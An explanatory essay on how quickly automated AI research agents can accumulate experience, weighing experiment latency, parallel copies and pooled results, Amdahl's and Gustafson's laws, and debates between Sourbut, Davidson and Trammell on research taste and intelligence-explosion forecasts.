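# How fast AI researchers can gain experience: waiting for experiments and pooling results across parallel copies

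## What research experience is and what sets its rate

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. In machine learning, where people build AI systems by training them on data, most of those experiments are training runs, and an agent learns what works partly from the results of its own runs. Its research experience is the set of results it has seen and can use to choose its next experiment.

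How quickly that stock can grow matters to people who forecast AI progress. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that many experts want to know when AI will take over AI research entirely, because they expect progress to speed up massively once it does. The owner of an automated researcher can start a thousand copies of it, which nobody can do with a human scientist. But if a training run takes a week, a thousand copies have to wait just as long for the result as one copy would.

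### How a machine-learning experiment runs

People who train language models usually start from a baseline, a design that already works, and test changes to it. They change one thing at a time, such as the mix of training text or part of the model's internal design, and keep everything else constant. Practitioners call this kind of test an ablation. If they changed two things at once, they couldn't tell which one had improved the score. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, describes this routine first-hand in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written after it trained a small language model named SmolLM3.

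The model is then trained on a long stream of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token slightly better. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The final SmolLM3 had three billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for 30 days, so Hugging Face could not test every idea at full size.

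Then the researcher evaluates the trained model. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, takes the least work to compute, but it can be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to guess, though the model may be no more capable. So researchers also test the model with sets of questions on topics such as school science and common sense, and compare its scores with the baseline's.

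Interpretation is the step that calls for judgement, because the gap between two scores may be noise and a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. Hugging Face's team will rule out a change that hurts a small model, but wants a reasonably long run before it trusts one that helps. If the change holds up, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test.

These steps also require a good deal of surrounding work. Someone has to write the code for the experiment, find free chips to run it on, and watch the run. Epoch AI has broken AI research down into more than sixty tasks, which include catching problems in a run as they emerge and getting the run working properly again.

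### What a result teaches that a paper does not record

Scientific papers do not make excellent training text for language models, despite the knowledge they contain, and they can even hurt the performance of small models. Hugging Face suggests that their narrow academic style is the reason. A researcher who expected papers to work well and ran the test learns something about one dataset, and probably also becomes lastingly suspicious of arguments that "high-quality text" will produce a "better model". That suspicion will shape the researcher's later choices, but people don't record such lessons in results tables.

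Papers leave out a lot of what researchers learn. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of loss. First, researchers write up a branching search as a straight story, dropping the failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and abandoned approaches. Second, they describe the method in enough detail to convince a reviewer, but not enough for someone to rebuild it. The missing tricks and settings pass from person to person inside a laboratory, or outsiders recover them by painstaking reverse-engineering. According to *Scaling Science* (2026), papers also often omit observations that nobody could explain, and other laboratories may then repeat experiments that have already failed.

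So the person who ran the experiments has a record of guesses and outcomes that readers of the paper never see. Liu and colleagues point out that every rejection and revision is also a signal about what good research looks like. With enough of these signals, a researcher develops research taste, the skill of judging which experiments or ideas are worth trying before their results are known. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests this skill in AI models, treats judging research proposals as a core part of research because a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time or resources.

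Research taste is slow to learn because feedback is slow, according to the AI researcher Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Finding out whether an idea was good often takes months of work, so a researcher can do this for only a few ideas a year. Olah suggests that asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas is far quicker, though the ratings are usually less reliable than the results of carrying out the ideas.

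A run adds to experience only if it produces an informative outcome, meaning a result that changes what the researcher expects or does next. This excludes a run that crashed because of a typo, an accidental repeat of a colleague's test, and a test whose answer was never in doubt. A disappointing result can be highly informative, as long as somebody thought the idea might work.

### Counting outcomes and counting rounds

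Experiment latency is the clock time from deciding on an experiment to having its result, including any wait for free chips and the evaluation at the end. Width is the number of experiments under way at the same time. With the informative share, meaning the fraction of results that are informative outcomes, these give the rate at which experience comes in:

**informative outcomes per unit time = width × informative share ÷ latency**

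Leaving the informative share aside, this is a case of Little's law, a theorem about queues. The law states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there (Little and Graves, 2008, *Little's Law*). It holds for any system in a steady state, regardless of the number of servers or the order in which they work. In one of the paper's examples, a chip factory starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average, so each wafer spends an average of 45 days in the factory. Although the factory also finishes 1,000 wafers a day, a customer with a new design still waits 45 days to see it.

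Research has the same split between the flow of results and the wait for any one of them. A researcher who wants to use one result in designing the next experiment has to wait out the full latency each time, so a second count is needed:

**successive rounds in a period = period ÷ latency**

Running more copies in parallel does not increase the number of successive rounds of experiments. Suppose a thousand copies of a research agent each run two-hour experiments, one after another, for 30 days. That is 720 hours, so they complete 360 rounds and get 360,000 results. If one result in ten is informative, the copies collect 36,000 informative results but have only 360 chances to change course based on what they found.

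If the same thousand copies have to wait on training runs that take three months, they get four rounds of experiments a year. That gives them 4,000 results, which is a lot by the standards of a human career, but they have to design all the experiments in a round before seeing any of its results. A million copies would get four million results a year, but still in four rounds.

Both calculations assume that every copy has the chips it needs. If the thousand copies share a cluster with room for only 250 two-hour runs, the cluster finishes 125 runs an hour. With a thousand experiments always running or queued, Little's law gives a latency of eight hours, so the copies complete 90 rounds and get 90,000 results in a month. A team of 250 copies with no queue would get the same number of results, but over 360 rounds, so it would have more chances to use what it learned. Adding the other 750 copies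 quadruples the latency without producing any more results.

How much the number of rounds matters depends on the project's serial depth, which is the number of experiments that must run one after another because each depends on the previous result. Suppose a team has twelve changes to test, and each test takes a day and a half, as Hugging Face's ablation does. If the team adds each successful change to the baseline before testing the next, the serial depth is twelve and the work takes 18 days, however many machines it has. With twelve machines, it could instead test all the changes separately against the original baseline, then run the successful ones together as a check. This reduces the serial depth to two and the time to three days, but it is a different experiment because the changes aren't tested in combination until the end.

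Pooling means making each parallel copy's results available to all the others. If the thousand copies in the two-hour case don't pool, each ends the month with only its own 360 results, many of which will duplicate another copy's. Pooling lets each copy draw, in principle, on all 360,000. A developer can pool results by training the underlying model on what all the copies found, so that every copy starts out with those lessons. Copies can also pool through shared records. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes one design, in which a separate "curator" agent turns the code and logs from each failed attempt into a short entry in a bank shared by the whole project. Among human scholars, knowledge of failed attempts spreads mostly by word of mouth, because scholars gain little by publicising their failures.

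Pooling results raises the informative share, because copies can look up a result instead of producing it again. It does not change the number of rounds, because nobody can share a result before the run has finished.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met a version of this problem in the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in typical programs went on data "housekeeping" that seemed to have to happen in sequence, and he reckoned that even after generous savings this overhead alone would hold a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper has no equations in it. The formula that now carries his name is

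**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)**

where n is the number of workers and s is the share of a single worker's time that goes on steps nobody can do in parallel. As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ s and never passes it.

A research project that would take one copy 1,000 days might include 40 days of experiments that each depend on the one before, with the other 960 days of work freely divisible among copies. The serial fraction s is then 0.04. With 1,024 copies, the 960 days shrink to less than one, and the project takes just under 41 days. This is about 24 times faster than one copy working alone, and adding more copies could not raise the speed-up above 25, because the 40 days of dependent experiments would remain.

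The formula holds for a task of fixed size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people seldom use parallel machines that way, because they take on bigger problems when they have more processors. He therefore fixed the running time and let the parallel part of the work grow with the number of processors. The speed-up is then n − (n − 1)s, where s is now the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. With 1,024 processors and a serial share of 4 per cent, the speed-up is about 983.

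The figures 24 and 983 differ because the first counts rounds and the second counts outcomes. Amdahl's formula, which gives 24, is the one to use for estimating how soon a thousand copies will finish a particular project with a chain of dependent steps. Gustafson's, which gives 983, is for estimating how much work they will get through by the end of the month.

### Faster thinking, more copies, shorter experiments

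There are several ways to speed up research, and they affect different parts of the calculation. The counts above left out the time an agent spends thinking between experiments. The table includes that time. It assumes a single copy that spends an hour studying each result and choosing the next test, then waits two hours for the outcome, and it shows what happens over 30 days when one thing improves tenfold and the rest stays the same.

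| Change | Time per cycle | Rounds | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 240 | 240 |
| The copy thinks ten times faster | 2.1 hours | 343 | 343 |
| Ten copies instead of one | 3 hours | 240 | 2,400 |
| The experiment is ten times shorter | 1.2 hours | 600 | 600 |

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the cycle. If each round consists of an hour of thinking and a three-month experiment, thinking ten times faster saves 54 minutes per round. An agent could instead keep the hour and do ten hours' worth of thinking in it. It would complete the same number of rounds, but a larger share of them might be informative because the agent would pick better tests.

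More copies add results in proportion, as long as there are chips for them, and add no rounds at all.

Shorter experiments give researchers results sooner, and they usually need less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers shorten runs by training a smaller model or by training on less text. According to Data Science Dojo, each run takes five minutes in autoresearch, an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to tuning a small language model. But short runs can answer fewer questions. Hugging Face left tests of maths word problems and code-writing out of its one-billion-parameter ablations, because a model that has trained so briefly usually can't do tasks that require writing out an answer. A change that mainly improved a model's coding could therefore go undetected in such an experiment.

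## The view that waiting for experiments sets the pace

If short runs can't answer the important questions, researchers have to wait for long ones. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said in the June 2025 Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that he expects the wait to grow. Reasoning models do better when they think longer before answering, so developers want to extend that thinking from minutes to days and then weeks. But each evaluation of a model that thinks for three weeks will take at least three weeks. Brown grants that researchers can run some experiments at the same time, but says that for much of the work they need one set of results before they can choose the next experiment. He called this the strongest case for long timelines, the view that the most powerful AI is still a long way off.

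### Taste as a stock that wears out

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and research, thinks that researchers acquire research taste by observing experiments, their own or other people's, and that general intelligence can't replace it. He argues that the best reasoner in the world, even with everyone else's knowledge, would have to run experiments to discover anything new.

Sourbut compares taste to a capital stock, such as a factory's machinery, which loses value unless the owner keeps investing. Researchers forget things, and as the field moves on, intuitions formed on older models fit newer ones less well. Suppose a team's experiments add 10 units of taste a month, and the team loses 5 per cent of its stock each month. The stock levels off at 200 units, where the monthly loss is also 10 units. If the team doubles its experiments, the stock levels off at 400 instead. But if the extra experiments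 also move the field along twice as fast, so that the team loses 10 per cent a month, the stock levels off at 200 again.

For the same reason, Sourbut expects that training AI systems on textbooks, laboratory logs and interviews with experts would give them only a one-off boost, which would fade as the field moved on.

An agent with weak taste could try to make up for it by thinking harder about each experiment, but Sourbut expects the returns to fall off steeply. In the simplest version, the agent generates many ideas and picks the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. So each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before, even if the agent can always tell which idea is best. Sourbut accepts that real reasoning may do better,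 because an agent can also refine its ideas.

That leaves experiments as the main source of taste. Sourbut thinks that twice the computing power lets researchers run about twice as many experiments, but he counts experiments for less when they run in parallel. A researcher who runs k experiments in parallel can't use any of the results to design the others, and so learns less than from k experiments in sequence. In principle, running them in sequence can't be worse, because the researcher could always ignore the early results and run the same k experiments.

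*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares the two approaches in language models searching for solutions to discovery tasks. Some form of sequential search generally scored higher, though the best form varied with the task and the model. The sequential searches also produced a narrower range of candidates, and the range shrank as they went on. AI researchers may therefore stay too close to what has already worked and lose part of the advantage of seeing earlier results.

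Sourbut offers his account as reasoned opinion and has no measurement of how fast taste loses its value. If intuitions from today's experiments still hold in five years, a developer could build up a large stock once and rely on it, but if they become outdated in months, the developer has to keep running experiments at the frontier.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Sourbut's discount makes each extra parallel experiment worth less, but it doesn't determine whether adding researchers ever stops helping. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that, at any given time, there is a point beyond which adding more researchers has no benefit.

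Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, compares research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice. Doubling its researchers therefore helps only if it can split the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

Economists' standard models allow for some of this waste, but they put no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the usual equation, from the economist Charles Jones. At a given level of technology, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand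 times as fast.

Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore adds a limit to the model:

**effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and the parallelization ceiling**

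Raw input means researchers, computing power and so on. The ceiling depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents on one project. If today's tools let a project use at most 1,000 agents, 10,000 agents will achieve no more than 1,000 would. Better tools raise the ceiling, but building them takes research that is subject to the same constraints.

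One of Trammell's two reasons for expecting a ceiling in AI research is serial depth, meaning that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. This applies within experiments too, since a training run consists partly of computations that depend on earlier results. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments side by side, but it needs a technical advance such as faster chips to shorten each one. It also can't avoid working in sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a ten-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

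The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million pieces of work that don't duplicate one another, and they have to learn from each other's results. Trammell concedes that the switch from human to AI researchers could produce a "large one-time jump" in how many can usefully work together, because copies of an AI system can start with identical parameters and the same background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. However, the jump would only raise the limit on how many can work together, and a fast-growing population of copies could still reach it.

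A drawback of identical copies is that they tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually fix this by training the copies to differ.

All this matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, and progress keeps accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

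- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling doesn't get in the way and the standard forecast survives.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

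Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so forecasters can learn little about the ceiling from past growth rates. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and looking for the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

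### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much a sudden supply of AI copies would help them. It published the answers in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked each person to imagine that an AI company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much mental labour. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

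The five expected progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. The speed-ups in this table are calculated from the times they gave.

| Researcher | Usual time for the progress, and time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
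| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Most of the interviewees said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, but they disagreed about how far the copies could get around it. When asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the copies used smaller experiments wherever possible, Researcher 1 said 5 per cent and Researcher 3 said ten times. One interviewee warned that some methods work only at a large scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

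These are guesses by five people the interviewers found through their professional contacts. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress, so their estimates may be too high. They also made these estimates long before they could watch agents like autoresearch work. Still, even the most optimistic of the five expected 900 times the labour to produce only 20 times the progress.

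### Is a tenth of research serial?

Amdahl's formula can turn those estimates into a serial share, the fraction of the original research time that extra labour cannot shorten. If 900 times the labour speeds up research only 20 times, the serial share is about 5 per cent. If it speeds up research twofold, the share is about half.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a person directing AI agents through a task made up of many small decisions. The agents can handle the routine decisions, but the person has to make the novel ones, which correspond to the serial share in Amdahl's law. Applying this to science as a whole, Liang assumes that 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and 10 per cent is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before. On that assumption, extra agents can speed up science by at most ten times. Liang offers this as an explanation for a forecast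 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Liang assumed the 10 per cent figure to match the forecast, but it doesn't match very well. Even if the routine work took no time at all, the speed-up would be tenfold and a century would take 10 years. Getting down to 5 years would require a serial share of 5 per cent. With the tenfold speed-up of the routine work that Liang calls plausible, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, and the century takes 19 years. If the true share were 1 per cent, the limit would be a hundredfold, so without a measurement of the share, the formula can support almost any forecast.

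The serial work in Liang's model is thinking, and Liang concedes that an AI system thinking a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of insights in a few days. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, and Liang leaves laboratory experiments and clinical trials out of the model, treating them as an additional delay. So even if Liang is right that insights have to come one after another, that is a reason to doubt the value of more copies, and it doesn't establish how long the copies would have to wait for experiments.

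Liang also assumes that agents don't learn during a task, and calls this the assumption most likely to fail. It is especially doubtful for a research agent, because an agent that learns from its experiments can handle decisions on Friday that were new to it on Monday.

### Scarce computing power and scarce time

Forethought's summary of the interviews gives computing power as the main bottleneck, yet most of the interviewees talked about how long experiments take. One of them did describe a shortage of computing power, with a backlog of tasks waiting to run. These are different problems, though people often merge them. Doubling a laboratory's chips would let it run twice as many experiments if they have been queueing, but it would not shorten the wait for an experiment that already has its chips and needs a week to run.

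The problems of limited computing power and limited time overlap, because a laboratory can often shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, though only up to a point. Sourbut's main claim, that the number of experiments drives progress, is about computing power, while his discount for parallel experiments is about time. Trammell's point that a single training run has steps that must happen in order is also about time.

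A second report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats scarce chips and scarce time as separate obstacles with different remedies. If chips are scarce, researchers can develop more efficient algorithms, so that each experiment needs less computing power, or run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If time is scarce, the developer has to shorten the training itself. If researchers made a two-month training run 30 times more efficient, the developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

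Two mathematical models show why time can hold back progress even when computing power is plentiful. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, follows what happens when a small improvement in AI makes later AI research more productive. He defines a number R, which compares that gain with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements build on themselves. As research throughput rises, the growth rate of an improvement approaches a limit:

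**maximum growth rate = ln R ÷ τ**

Here τ is the delay before an improvement returns as greater research ability in a successor system. The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, so if R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, it can at most double every six months. More experiments bring growth closer to that limit, but the developer has to halve the cycle for the effect to double every three months. Burtsev adds that coordination problems could slow research before it gets near the limit, citing Trammell.

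Ord reaches a similar result for the most extreme forecasts, in which capability heads towards infinity by a particular date. This can't happen if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, however fast the improvements grow, because the time per cycle has to shrink rapidly towards zero. But Ord's result still allows growth faster than exponential, so a developer whose training runs always took three months could make very rapid progress if each cycle brought a large enough improvement.

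## The view that many copies can pool enough experience

Copies of a research agent could pool their results and so, in effect, see every experiment that a large laboratory runs, which no human researcher does. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, thinks that AI systems could therefore gather more experience in a year than a human expert gets in a lifetime, so he doesn't expect a shortage of experience to hold them up for long.

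Sourbut accepts much of this view, though he thinks nothing can replace experiments. In *You can't skip exploration* (2025), he writes that copies could share their observations directly, and that together they could observe far more than the longest-lived human expert. They could also discuss each result at much greater length. But they would still have to get the experience from somewhere, and a lot of existing research taste is either unwritten or kept private by companies.

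### Davidson and Sourbut on frontier experience

The two argued about this in the comments under Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, without extra chips. Sourbut objected that it would make AI systems very good at things like writing fast code, where experience is easy to get, but that they might be no better than human novices in fields where data is scarce, such as chemistry, which can't be learned by experimenting with computer chips.

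Davidson replied that the explosion itself needs only experience of AI research, which the copies would generate in parallel. For other fields, Sourbut had mentioned gathering data through interviews with experts, robots and sensors, and people in headsets who follow an AI system's instructions. Davidson thought those methods would supply more data in under a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime.

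Sourbut accepted that there would be more data, but doubted that enough of it would be the right kind. He thought a researcher needs contact with frontier experiments (experiments at the edge of current knowledge), at least through other people's accounts, to develop taste that is useful there. Davidson agreed to give frontier experience more weight, but pointed out that human experts don't have much of it either. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might experience 10, while an AI system that learns from all its copies would experience all 1,000.

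Sourbut's only reservation about this example was that humans learn from one another too. They lose some information in the process, but he thought the transfer within a single laboratory was "probably quite high". He concluded that he and Davidson had basically the same model with somewhat different numbers. He was still unsure whether AI could surpass the best human taste within a year in most fields, but thought it more feasible in fields where researchers can do much of their work on computers.

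Davidson's example gives the number of experiments per step but not how long a step takes. Even if the copies pool their results, someone still has to run the 1,000 experiments. Pooling speeds up the next step only if the copies learn enough from the last one to need fewer experiments or to run them sooner.

### A year of pooled results against a human career

Neither of them put numbers on the lifetime comparison. Suppose a researcher closely follows five experiments a week, including her colleagues', for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. She sees 10,000 results in her career. If one in 20 comes from the frontier, that is 500 frontier results.

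Suppose that 1,000 copies of a research agent each finish one experiment a day and pool their results. They get 365,000 results in a year, or 36.5 times as many as she sees in her career. How they compare with her on frontier results depends on what share of their experiments are at the frontier.

| Frontier share of the copies' experiments | Frontier results in a year | Equivalent in human careers |
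|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,250 | 36.5 |
| 1% | 3,650 | 7.3 |
| 0.1% | 365 | 0.7 |

The copies match her career if about one experiment in 730 is at the frontier. A developer might hope to get there by simply starting more copies, but in AI research a frontier experiment often needs a great deal of computing power, and extra copies don't bring any. Davidson gives a formula for the number of large experiments a laboratory can run:

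**near-frontier experiments = 100 × total computing power ÷ computing power of a frontier training run**

The 100 is there because he counts an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The number of copies does not appear in the formula.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a news report that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training. If all the research computing power went into experiments that each used 1 per cent as much as the year's training, there would be about 33 experiments. At 0.1 per cent, there would be about 333, two-thirds of the 500 in the imagined career, and a million copies would have to share their results.

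The true number may be much higher. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that most computing power for research and development goes to producing data and internal research rather than final training runs. If research used three times as much computing power as the final training run, there would be room for 300 experiments at 1 per cent of that run's size, or 3,000 at a thousandth. But a diligent human could read 300 internal reports in a year, so the copies would have little advantage if only the larger experiments mattered.

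The comparison therefore turns on how many frontier results a person already learns from. If the copies and the person work in laboratories that run the same number of frontier experiments each year, then

**years of human experience gained per year = share of results each copy learns from ÷ share one person learns from**

In Davidson's example, each copy learns from every result and a person learns from 1 per cent of them, so the copies gain 100 years of experience in a year, or two and a half 40-year careers. This result depends on how much colleagues learn from one another, a point on which Sourbut had reservations. If meetings and internal reports let the person learn from 10 per cent of results, the copies gain only ten years, a quarter of a career, and the claim about a lifetime fails.

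His view that taste wears out supports Davidson's argument. If only the last five years of a career are still useful, the copies have to match five years of experience instead of 40. They would do so in six months even if the person they are compared with learns from 10 per cent of the results. However, the copies' own experience would also wear out, and sooner if they sped up progress in the field.

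Sourbut also suggests comparing AI with whole research organisations, since these already outlive their members. Between them, a laboratory's past and present staff have seen all of its experiments, but they can't pass their experience to each other directly, and committees of experts are slow. In this comparison, the AI copies would have no more experience in total than the laboratory's staff, but each copy could use all of it.

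### Learning more from each result

The comparison so far assumes that a copy learns as much from a result as a person does. Today's AI systems usually have lower sample efficiency, meaning they need many more examples than a person to learn a new skill. Forethought estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. If a copy needed 100 times as many experimental results as a person to learn the same lesson, the 100 years of experience in Davidson's example would be worth one year of a person's experience. The gap may be much narrower in practice, because a model can also learn from material in its prompt, which takes far less data than training.

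In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* (2026), Davidson argues that automated researchers would find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a human does. They could develop it inside a data centre, on tasks they can do and check there. Davidson thinks a good learning algorithm would then carry over from AI research to other work, just as the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

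With such an algorithm, an AI system would learn a lot from a modest amount of real-world data. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Davidson concedes that this wouldn't work for skills specific to one role, which an AI system would have to learn by shadowing the one person in that role.

He also admits that AI systems will have trouble learning to use their own inventions. Current models know the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A few papers by the inventors won't be enough for models that learn so inefficiently, so the systems may be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax".

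Copies can make up for a lack of experience by practising. Davidson points out that no human will ever have ten years' experience with a brand-new technique, while thousands of copies can practise it in parallel. If 3,650 copies each spent a day on it, they would have ten years' practice between them. But no copy would have had a second day to apply what it learned on the first, so it's not clear how much of a ten-year veteran's judgement they would have.

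Davidson expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. He imagines one that would otherwise take four months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the extra difficulties, the first stage might take six months and the second a month and a half. Both stages are 50 per cent longer, so the second is still much shorter than the first. This pattern holds only if each new method is about as hard to learn as the one before. He would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the total time.

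A reader commenting on the essay raised the harder problem that keeping research taste current may itself require good sample efficiency. If so, AI systems couldn't rely on an explosion to provide that efficiency. Davidson answers that humans would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, while AI made up for its weaknesses with speed and numbers. That seems plausible for the early stages, though it leaves people doing some of the work that depends most on taste.

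Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that better sample efficiency would be enough. He told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and talked through the job, he would expect to need months of recordings to begin with, and he would expect the first attempt to learn from them to fail. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process.

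### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Pooling is no use without results to pool, so Davidson also has to explain where the experiments would come from if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Economists often describe production with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. With equal weights, and research computing K and researchers' labour L both set to 1 today, it is

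**pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from a study of US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so the ceiling would be at least 32 times today's pace.

He bases this on what researchers could do with abundant labour. They could design better experiments, make their code run faster, and stop bad runs early. If half of all runs were hopeless and researchers could spot these after a tenth of the usual time, stopping them then would let the same chips run about 1.8 times as many experiments. More efficient algorithms would also free up chips for further experiments.

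A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and their number stays fixed because frontier models grow too. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. A commenter replies that an individual company may have kept its own number steady. It could run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size for half the cost of the main training run, however large that run became.

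Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They found that it could do so easily when they treated computing power as the input, but when they used near-frontier experiments instead, extra labour achieved almost nothing without more experiments. They had only 27 data points. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their second result is weak evidence against Davidson.

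Most of Davidson's remedies reduce the need for chips, but only some, such as smaller experiments and early stopping, also save time. Davidson accepts that having to run experiments one after another will slow progress somewhat, but he doubts that it imposes a hard limit, because no other science has reached a point where more research effort was useless. Overall, he estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion large enough to multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

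### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure, such as how long informative experiments take. Longer experiments give the copies fewer chances to use what they have learned, however well they share it. The wait does less harm if the copies can answer most questions in parallel than if each question depends on the previous answer. The copies will gain little from pooling unless it works much better than meetings and reports do in a human laboratory. They could also skip some experiments if they could predict the results accurately enough. Even a complete record of every experiment helps only as far as a copy can use it to make better choices. Davidson expects this to become easier as AI learns from fewer examples, while Sourbut expects the copies to need new experiments for as long as the field keeps changing.

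## How long an informative experiment takes

Machine-learning experiments take from a few minutes to several months. Karpathy's autoresearch uses five-minute training runs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small language models, and allowed about 30 minutes of training per attempt. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The median training run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

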